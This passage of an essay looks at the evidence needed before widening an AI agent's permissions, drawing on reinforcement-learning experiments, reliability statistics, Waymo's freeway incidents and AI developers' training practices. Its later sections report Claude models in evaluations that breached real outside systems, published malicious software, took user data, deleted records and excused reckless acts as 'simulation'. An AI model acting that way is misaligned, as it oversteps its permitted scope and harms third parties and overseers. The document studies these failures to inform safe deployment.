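| Carr and colleagues, gradual removal | Consequences of a few attempts | Yes | Very few violations |
| Wagener and colleagues, looking ahead | Penalties | No | Consistently safe |
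| Wagener and colleagues, simple rule | Penalties, probably too late | No | Consistently unsafe |

Agents generally did well if they had received labels, penalties or real consequences for blocked actions during training, and badly if a mask had hidden those actions from them. The agents that piloted spacecraft in Turchetta and colleagues' study fit this pattern, since rescues earned them no reward during training. The HalfCheetah agents trained with the simple rule are the exception, and they suggest that an agent needs the information while it can still choose a better action.

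It is harder to explain why the strategy game agent remained partly competent while the Craftax agents collapsed. In the strategy game, the agent needs the same one or two units at almost every step, so a strong preference for them remains useful without the mask. In Craftax, the set of possible actions changes constantly, and an agent needs to recognise when each one will work. This may account for the gap, but the two studies also used different networks and tasks, and none of the experiments varied one of these factors while holding the others constant.

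Changing an agent's settings after training can greatly change how often it takes an action it has practised. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) trained an agent to play Coup, a card game in which players can lie about their cards. The agent was free to lie during training, and it chose its actions only to win. Its network separately estimated the rewards from lying, but this estimate had no weight in the agent's choices. When the researchers raised the weight to 1 after training, the agent lied up to 70% of the time and won less often. When they made the weight negative, the agent almost stopped lying and won about as often as before.

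This agent could learn from the results of its own lies during training, so the researchers could make it lie more or less without training it further. They changed its incentives rather than its permissions, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a blocked action is allowed. It does show how quickly a practised behaviour can appear when a setting changes. Before widening an agent's permissions, a company should therefore check whether the agent practised the newly permitted action at an earlier stage of training.

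In the tests that removed a mask or shield, the best response was mostly to keep avoiding whatever the restriction had blocked. The masked choices in the two game studies achieved nothing at that moment, and the blocked moves in the robot and grid tasks usually risked a failure. Sending a message, by contrast, is often the most useful thing the office agent could do, yet an agent that never sent one would count as a success by the standards of the shield experiments. A closer test would take an action that is sometimes valuable and sometimes harmful, block it throughout training, then allow it and measure both the benefits and the damage.

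## How much evidence each widening needs

The company has to decide whether to grant the next permission before anyone has run such a test on its agent. It has six months of good grades from work under the restriction, and it needs to know how strongly they support granting that permission.

### Two agents with the same record

Suppose two office agents have a tool that deletes mail, but a restriction blocks every call to it throughout training. Both agents now leave the tool alone. The careful agent does so because people may need the messages, while the deterred agent is avoiding a 1-point penalty for each blocked call. Deleting a message would still be worth 0.1 points to the deterred agent, so it will start emptying the mailbox once calls go through.

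Under the restriction, both agents take every action with the same probability in every situation. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the log on the company's opinion:

$$\frac{P(\text{careful}\mid\text{log})}{P(\text{deterred}\mid\text{log})} = \frac{P(\text{log}\mid\text{careful})}{P(\text{log}\mid\text{deterred})}\times\frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{deterred})}$$

Both agents would produce this log with the same probability, so the first fraction on the right is 1. A company that starts at even odds is still at even odds after a million entries. A log of attempted actions doesn't help either, because neither agent attempts a deletion. If an agent could have learned that an override was there, a record of never triggering it is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

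The good grades are some evidence that the agent will delete mail properly. They make it less likely that the agent misreads mail or ignores instructions, and an agent with those faults would probably delete badly too. But the grades don't help distinguish between these two agents.

Researchers have produced the same ambiguity in games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one of their tests, in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed a key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent competently kept collecting keys it had no use for. The training rewards could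 not distinguish an agent that valued open boxes from one that valued keys.

*CoinRun* (2023) states the general condition. The agent acts as if it were maximising some other reward R′ in both training and use, but this is also the best behaviour for the intended reward R only in training. For the deterred agent, R′ rewards a short mailbox with no refused calls. The game experiments changed the surroundings instead of the permissions, so they are only an analogy, but in both cases behaviour during training doesn't show which reward the agent is pursuing. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) attributes the problem to either training that is too uniform or a proxy that tracks the goal only during training, and a restriction can cause both.

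The company has to see what the agent chooses to delete when deletion works, or at least appears to. Testing the agent's competence would not be enough, because the deterred agent may know which messages people need and still pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem to include only models that are capable of pursuing the intended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that greater competence can make things worse, since the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

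### What a clean record rules out

Once the agent is deleting messages, each deletion is a trial, and the company can calculate what a run of successes proves. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study of driverless cars, use a standard formula from reliability testing:

$$C = 1 - R^{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Here n is the number of independent trials without a failure, R is the probability that a single trial goes well, and C is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is about −3. If the failure rate F = 1 − R is small, ln R is close to −F, so n is about 3/F. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An agent with a failure rate above that bound would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all n trials without a failure.

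| Uses without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 50,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 |

Fifty thousand uses a day is realistic. Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless taxi rides a day in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

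One failure in the record raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Measuring the failure rate takes far more data than showing that it is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, so an agent that fails once in 1,000 uses would need about 96,000 uses.

The acceptable failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure does. Suppose the company gains 1 point from each correct deletion and loses 500 from each wrong one. Deleting is then worthwhile only if the agent is wrong less than about once in 500 deletions, and the company needs about 1,500 deletions without an error to show this.

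The company's confidence after those 1,500 deletions should also depend on its confidence beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem, objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage, and argues that confidence after a clean record still depends heavily on what the developer could justify before it. Suppose the office agent either never deletes a needed message or does so once in 500 deletions. A company that gave the second possibility a 10% chance should lower this to about 0.5% after 1,500 clean deletions. A company that gave it 90% should still give it about 31%.

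### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,500 deletions were 15 batches of 100 copies of the same newsletter, the agent in effect made only 15 decisions. The upper bound is then about 18%, not 0.2%.

It also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Suppose employees let the agent practise only on newsletters, but 5% of the mail in general use is contracts. The agent could have a clean record in the trials and still get every contract wrong, which would make its overall failure rate at least 5%.

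The bound also depends on somebody noticing the harm. If employees spot only one wrong deletion in five, the bound rises from 3/n to 15/n. The 1,500 apparently clean deletions would then be consistent with an error rate as high as one in 100. Delay has the same effect, since nobody may look for a deleted contract until the annual audit.

Strictly speaking, an update to the model resets the trial count to zero, because the old trials tested a different agent. If a company updates its agent every month and the agent makes 200 deletions a day, no version will get far past 6,000 trials. The old record can justify some initial confidence in the new version, but how much depends on what changed, and a small change to a neural network's training can alter its behaviour in situations nobody thought to check.

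### Checking the results every day

The 1,500-deletion test is valid only if the company runs it once. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 500 has a 5% chance of passing. But a manager who wants the permission may restart the count after each failure and stop at the first clean run of 1,500. The agent will then eventually pass, after about 9,600 deletions on average, or 48 days at 200 a day. Even if an engineer repairs the agent before each new attempt, and ten repairs in a row achieve nothing, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of the ten further tests.

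The single test also often fails good agents. An agent that makes a mistake in only one of every 2,500 deletions, one-fifth of the limit, still has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,500 deletions and failing.

Statisticians have tests that remain valid whenever the company stops. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1:

$$M = \left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)^{n-k}\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{k}$$

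M is the agent's score after n deletions, k of them wrong. The company chooses in advance the failure rate it wants to rule out, p (here 1 in 500), and the failure rate it hopes for, q (here 1 in 2,500). Each correct deletion multiplies the score by 1.0016, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.2. The agent passes when the score reaches 20.

If the agent's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, p = 0.002, the average multiplier is 0.998 × (0.9996/0.998) + 0.002 × 0.2 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If the failure rate is higher, the score tends to shrink. In both cases, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check the score every hour and stop whenever it likes, and an agent at or above the failure limit will still have at most a 5% chance of passing.

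With this freedom, a perfect run takes about 1,870 deletions, about 25% more than the 1,500 in the single test, but a mistake no longer ends the test. Each wrong deletion requires about 1,000 further correct ones to offset it, so a good agent can recover from one unlucky mistake.

The company can use a second score to decide when to withdraw a permission. With p still at 1 in 500 but q at 1 in 100, each wrong deletion multiplies the score by 5 and each correct one by 0.992. The score reaches 20, the level for withdrawal, if the agent makes two mistakes in its first 29 deletions or three in its first 230. An agent within the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. After a long good run, it takes more mistakes to reach that level, because hundreds of correct deletions will have pushed the score close to zero. The company should therefore start a new score at each stage and after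 each update.

Neither score repairs a test that contains only easy cases or misses most of the harm.

### A plan for the office agent

Suppose the agent would delete about 200 messages a day if allowed, and the limit is one wrong deletion in 500. Deleted messages stay in a trash folder for 30 days. "Pass score" and "rollback score" below are the two running scores.

| Stage | New data | Pass rule | Rollback trigger | Still unknown |
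|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, with nothing deleted | What the agent would delete, and whether employees agree | Pass score reaches 20, counting objections as failures | Rollback score reaches 20, or any proposal to delete a contract | What happens after a deletion |
| Replica of the mail system | What the agent does next, and how it handles planted hard cases | No losses in 300 different planted cases | Any deletion outside the assigned task | Whether real mail and people resemble the replica |
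| Real deletions, each with approval | Requests to restore messages | Pass score reaches 20, counting both refusals and restores | Rollback score reaches 20, or a restore fails | What the agent does without a reviewer, and harm after 30 days |
| Random 10% of live tasks, without approval | Results of unreviewed deletions, and a comparison with other tasks | Pass score reaches 20 | Rollback score reaches 20, or anyone loses a contract | Failures much rarer than 1 in 500, and effects of wider use |
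| General use | Up to 50,000 deletions a year | None, but the company reviews the record every quarter | The same triggers, or an update to the model | New kinds of mail, and very rare failures |

In the proposal stage, the delete tool has to appear to work. Otherwise the deterred agent would propose nothing and look as careful as the other agent. An agent that proposes nothing hasn't passed, because the score changes only when there is a proposal to judge. At 30 seconds per proposal, an employee would need about 16 hours to review the 1,870 proposals of a perfect run.

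The replica can test the agent on cases too dangerous or too rare to wait for, such as a signed contract whose subject line looks like a newsletter's, or a message that tells the agent to delete everything. If the agent handles 300 different cases with no losses, its failure rate on such cases is probably below 1%. Failures in a replica are more informative than successes, because a replica contains only the situations its designers thought of. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. It showed only 6 of 14 basic driving abilities and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests put no member of the public at risk, and they also revealed unsafe situations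 that nobody had known about.

In the third stage, refused deletions count as failures because counting only approved deletions would make the agent look better than it is. The stage takes about ten working days of deletions, plus another 30 days for people to notice that messages are missing.

Removing the reviewer is the largest step, so the fourth stage limits the agent to 20 deletions a day. Suppose the agent is wrong about one deletion in 50 without a reviewer. The rollback score would typically reach 20 after about 120 deletions, or six days, and people would lose two or three messages in that time. If the agent had the permission on every task, they would lose about 24 in six days. The limit also makes the stage slow, since a run of 1,870 deletions without an error takes 94 days.

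After a year of general use and 50,000 deletions without a mistake, the bound would be about 1 in 17,000, which is enough for ordinary mail but far from enough for an action such as erasing the company's whole archive. If one wrong erasure loses 500,000 points and a correct one gains 1, the company would need 1.5 million clean trials to justify the permission, which would take 30 years at the same rate. No practical test can provide that much evidence, so the company should rely on backups or leave the restriction in place.

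### Why the grants should be random

Choosing at random which tasks come with permission to delete gives the trial the same mix of tasks as general use, apart from chance. A manager who chose them would probably choose safe ones. Suppose half the mail is newsletters, where the agent is wrong once in 1,000 times, and half is customer mail, where it is wrong once in 50. A trial on newsletters alone would show a failure rate of 0.1%, but the rate in general use would be 1.05%.

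The draw also affects what the company can find out later. A log of the manager's choices has no deletions of customer mail, so the company can't use it to evaluate that part of general use. With a 10% draw, every kind of task has a known, positive probability of coming with the permission, as importance weighting requires. The log can then help the company evaluate policies that nobody had in mind during the trial. For example, the company could estimate the result of a policy that lets the agent delete only messages more than a year old, without running a new trial, provided that the agent deleted enough such messages in the first one.

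If the company raises the share in steps, it can combine the data from all of them. Kato and Kaneko show that the most precise combination weights each batch by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the agent had permission for 10% of tasks in one period and 50% in another of equal length. The variance from deletion results is proportional to 1/0.1 = 10 in the first period and 1/0.5 = 2 in the second. Weighting the two estimates equally gives a variance of (10 + 2)/4 = 3, while weights of one sixth and five sixths reduce it to about 1.7.

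Random grants can also reveal harms that nobody can trace to a particular action. Customers leave for many reasons, and an employee who reads a customer's file may not be able to tell whether a deleted message was one of them. If customers in the randomly chosen group leave more often than the rest, the deletions are probably responsible. But the company would need about 7,700 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in departures from 1% to 1.5%.

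The random draw should assign the permission to whole mailboxes, not single messages. Otherwise a deletion in a task with the permission could remove something that a task without it needs. The harm would then appear in both groups, and the comparison would understate it. Withholding the permission from a random 5% of mailboxes after general use begins is also worthwhile, because the company would still have a comparison group when it updates the agent.

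### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have been through most of these stages in public. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. When they published this, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

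By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the same distance as in that first calculation. Its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. It got around Kalra and Paddock's obstacle by measuring more common kinds of harm and by collecting the miles from cars already in service. The results are good evidence that the cars are safer than people where they drive, but Waymo collected them after the cars were allowed to drive without a human.

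Waymo can't compare its cars with human drivers by assigning trips at random, so it adjusts the human crash rates to reflect the areas where its cars drive most. It can't yet adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

The record also pools many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that the cars change constantly, so the miles may come from a system that no longer exists. Waymo replies that splitting the data by version would leave too little data for each one, that recent miles make up a growing share, and that it assesses each release separately before use. The point about recent miles is fair. The total was 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle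 Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so about a third of the miles date from the following six months.

All these comparisons cover only surface streets, which is a more serious gap when deciding whether to widen permissions. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has too few miles there to compare, so its published crash rates offered little guide to how its cars would do on them. The company widened access to freeways in stages. In January 2024, Waymo (2024) announced driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for its employees. In November 2025, Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced freeway trips for some public riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, after millions of freeway miles with employees and guests.

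The failures that followed involved roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists one car that drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, all in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June.

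On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets and returned to testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

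Millions of miles had not been enough to prevent this, partly because the relevant trial is an encounter with a construction zone, and most freeway miles have none. The failures were also not independent. The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days, since cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. The June update also made the cars a new system, so their handling of construction zones needed a new test.

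California's pass rule shows how little a fixed test distance can prove. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rule, which the state adopted in April 2026. A company must test cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to offer a commercial service. A car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate as high as about one every 17,000 miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a car would need to drive about 800,000 miles without one to show that it does no worse. The required distance does screen out very bad systems. At the rate Liu and colleagues measured, Autoware.Universe would crash about 150 times in 50,000 miles. For evidence beyond mileage, the state requires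 a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and its operation are safe.

The same regulations let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, locations or speed without shutting it down, so a company that fails at one stage need not lose all its earlier permissions. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on surface streets, providing more than half a million rides a week by the company's own count. The freeway order will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. If its cars passed 3,000 independent construction zones without entering one, the upper bound on the entry rate would still be one in 1,000.

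## Whether the problem carries over to language-model agents

Most agents described so far learned only from rewards, so they could find out about an action only by taking it. Many agents that companies now use run on language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text (pretraining). Post-training then adapts the model to particular kinds of work, often through reinforcement learning. Before an office agent built on such a model drafts its first email, it has already trained on accounts of many others, including some sent to the wrong person.

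### Knowledge from reading

Pretraining is the main reason to think that language-model agents might avoid the problem. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can always make up for missing data, but their proof doesn't rule out that an agent could do so with accurate knowledge from another source, and pretraining supplies a lot of it. The company's log contains no action with effects outside the office, but a language model has read that a sent message leaves the office and that the sender usually can't get it back. The model therefore has some basis for treating sending and drafting differently.

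A language model can also reason about an action before taking it. The office agent might write out what would happen if it emailed an internal price list to every customer, and then save the email as a draft instead of sending it. The developer can also let the agent practise in a replica of the mail system, where the "send" tool works and a second language model plays the customers.

The opposing argument is that a model can know about an action without having been trained on its consequences. Pretraining teaches the model to predict accounts of sent emails, which it can do well without using them to guide its actions. Those accounts are also about other people's emails. They may describe hundreds of customers who left after a rude reply, but they don't show whether a particular company's oldest client would leave. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's behaviour using rewards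 that reflect only what was possible in its training environment.

### Coverage in post-training

Pretraining helps because reinforcement learning on a language model usually works from the model's own attempts, so it can reward a good action only if the model tries it. Coverage is the probability that the model gives to good actions before this training starts. If coverage is 1%, there is about a 95% chance that 300 independent attempts include a good action. If it is one in a million, the model needs about 3 million attempts for the same chance. Pretraining can raise coverage from the second level to the first, since a network that started from random numbers would almost never write a sensible email by luck. Where coverage is low, reinforcement learning can reduce it further, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* found for agents that rarely switched.

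But this kind of coverage includes only attempts at a blocked action, not the results the action would have had. Pretraining may lead the office agent to call the "send" tool hundreds of times during training, but if the calls are blocked, they contain no information about how the recipients would have reacted.

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to what it was before reinforcement learning. With the usual form of this penalty, the best possible policy is

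$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\; e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

where π_ref is the earlier model, r is the reward for the action, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action that the earlier model never took stays at zero. Language models give almost every action some probability, however small, so few actions are out of reach.

Like the pessimistic methods, the penalty keeps an agent near its data. But a pessimistic office agent stays close to a log in which nobody sends anything, while a language model under this penalty stays close to a model that learned from human writing, and people often send emails. The penalty therefore gives the company no assurance that the agent won't use a new permission.

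A replica can also do more harm than a gap in the data, because it may supply the wrong reward. Suppose the office agent initially sends without checking the recipient in 2% of cases. In the replica, no real person receives anything, so a wrong address does no damage. Skipping the check saves time and earns 1 point, compared with 0.9 for checking. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of skipping the check by e², or about 7.4, and the probability rises to 13%. If the rewards had reflected the damage from real misdirected messages, so that skipping the check earned only 0.5 on average, the probability would have fallen to about 1 in 150,000, with no change in the model's reading.

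The theory therefore supports using pretraining to get an agent to try actions it would otherwise never consider, but gives much less reason to expect that pretraining will correct a missing or wrong reward.

### Training without the live internet

A decision by OpenAI made this a practical question in October 2026. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" in which it trains and evaluates its most advanced models. These models now use a stored version of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the change followed a series of incidents.

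Even when a model is trained entirely offline, customers still use it in agents that browse the live web, fill in forms and send messages. Releasing the model therefore widens its permissions for anything it can do only on the live web.

The size of the gap probably depends on the action. A stored news page looks much like a live one, so a model that learned to read stored pages should be able to read live ones. But a stored booking form isn't connected to a hotel. The developer can write a program to simulate the hotel's replies, but the model then learns from the programmer's assumptions about how a hotel would respond.

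The restriction is well justified because, as OpenAI points out, models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training, so live access would give the least finished models the widest reach. But these models then finish training without real results from the actions that customers will later allow them to take.

OpenAI widens the use of its models in steps, and a model needs a review before it moves from one step to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containment during research, then use by the company's own staff with alignment tests and close monitoring, then release with protections against misuse and misalignment. OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, and argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement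 learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of argument that California requires for driverless cars. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to analyse in advance.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more specific rules about access. Cybersecurity evaluations run without internet access by default, and evaluators check the isolation before each one. If an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting manual review.

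Like the staged plan for the office agent, these steps start with a replica and then move to real use. In both, the first evidence of how real people react comes from staff or customers.

### An unplanned widening

Some of Anthropic's models had already gained wider access by accident. In an alignment assessment updated in September 2026, Anthropic examines four incidents in which versions of its Claude models got into real outside systems without authorisation. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

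| Model | Its view of the situation, in its written reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Mostly called everything a simulation | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | Tested the connection and concluded that it had reached a replica of the whole internet | Got into an outside system, then stopped after realising that its target was real |
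| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated outside systems as part of the exercise | Gained control of an outside system and read one person's data, after failed attempts to abandon the task |

Each of the seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other case as serious.

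At one point in the run, Mythos 5's reasoning stated that publishing the software on the real internet would be an unacceptable attack, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of actions, described it as part of a simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the rest. The comparison is a little unfair, because only the copies were asked directly. Even so, the model had the knowledge that the optimistic argument relies on and mostly failed to apply it during the task.

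Anthropic identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

To separate these from an honest mistake, the researchers returned to particular points in the records, changed what the model had seen and ran it again. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it mentioned that possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, much as before. When it was told unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet, it did not publish the software by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

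Opus 4.7 reacted differently. It already believed that the company was real, so further evidence made almost no difference. It continued to engage with the company's system in about two-thirds of runs. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and most of that engagement was only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. This model lacked information about permission, which an agent's operator can supply.

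But an instruction can become less effective as the work goes on. A reminder to stay within the assigned targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more steps since reading it. An office agent might follow a rule about customer data at the start of a task and stop following it later, so the company should not rely on the opening instructions alone.

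### Repeating the scenario in simulation

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulation of the situation, with an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Over 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other two is large, but the two-point difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 could easily be chance.

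The rates are a poor guide to how often such harm would occur in ordinary use. Another AI system set up each scenario and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often a real agent meets an impossible task with unclear boundaries. In every harmful run, the model also expressed the belief, correct in this case, that the situation was fake in some way. A model that notices it is in a simulation can behave worse than it would outside one, so simulations are a weak test of whether it would be more careful with real people.

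All of this concerns offensive security work, where the task is to break into something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack and product safeguards apply, but it found a related problem in simulations of ordinary software and data work. When a task could not be finished without probing or breaking the limits of the test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour between versions.

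### Extrapolation or habit

The incidents differ from the mask and shield experiments in two ways. Anthropic's account doesn't establish that these models had no live access at any point in training, so their actions may not count as blocked in the strict sense. Also, where the models made a mistake, it was about which systems were real or which ones they had permission to attack. They could describe the harm in breaking into a company's systems, so they didn't misjudge an unfamiliar action the way a network might overestimate the value of sending.

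This would still be a failure of extrapolation if it happened because the model assumed it was in a simulation. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, and suggests that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was fake. In one case it used a colleague's credit card. The websites and applications were fake, so the assumption was correct in those tasks and became wrong only when the model reached the real internet. An agent that learned to send messages in a replica could likewise assume that real customers are fake.

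The evidence for this cause is weak. The excuse became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, whereas a habit that training rewarded should have become more common. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes across five models and also didn't increase. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

Anthropic's choice of training tasks probably contributed. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model earned a reward for accepting failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave a version from the middle of training a wider range of these tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8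 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

This is the best evidence here for practice in replicas, because the model learned to stop at an obstacle without harming anyone while it learned. But the researchers measured the improvement in simulations too, so how much of it would carry over to real systems is still unknown.

Anthropic now also asks evaluators to word restrictions as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An agent that believes an action is impossible has no reason to ask whether it is allowed, much like the masked agents that never needed to tell possible actions from impossible ones. If the internet connection turns out to work, the claim leaves the agent with no rule to follow, but the instruction still applies.

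### How users grant permissions

Outside the laboratory, users often widen an agent's permissions themselves by clicking "approve" partway through a task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use agents to write code. These agents may ask to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service, and the effects of these actions may never show up in the finished code.

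Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

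Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The researchers suspected that heavy users both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the link remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show whether the knowledge or the habit of approving without close review came first.

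Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let an agent work in 11 activities, from documentation to security. Average differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while average differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If this holds more widely, an agent's permissions depend more on who is using it than on the risks of the task.

The answers describe what people remember doing, and the sample does not represent developers in general. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and suspicious ones. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible.

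Wu and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's data from millions of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be moving from checking each request to watching the work and stepping in. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Watching works only for harm that a person can see and stop in time, so interrupting the agent after it has sent a harmful message is too late.

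These habits are a problem for a company that counts approved actions as evidence, because someone who approves an action without thinking hasn't judged whether it was right. A long record of such approvals can make an agent look more thoroughly tested than it is. Only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did, which would at least let someone check later.

The developers set fairly cautious conditions for granting more autonomy. In 66% of the 175 answers, they asked for more reliable work. But in 59%, they asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its mistakes.

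### Automatic checks on each action

A developer can also have a program approve actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model approves or blocks each proposed action that the user's rules don't already allow. If it blocks an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, the user has to decide.

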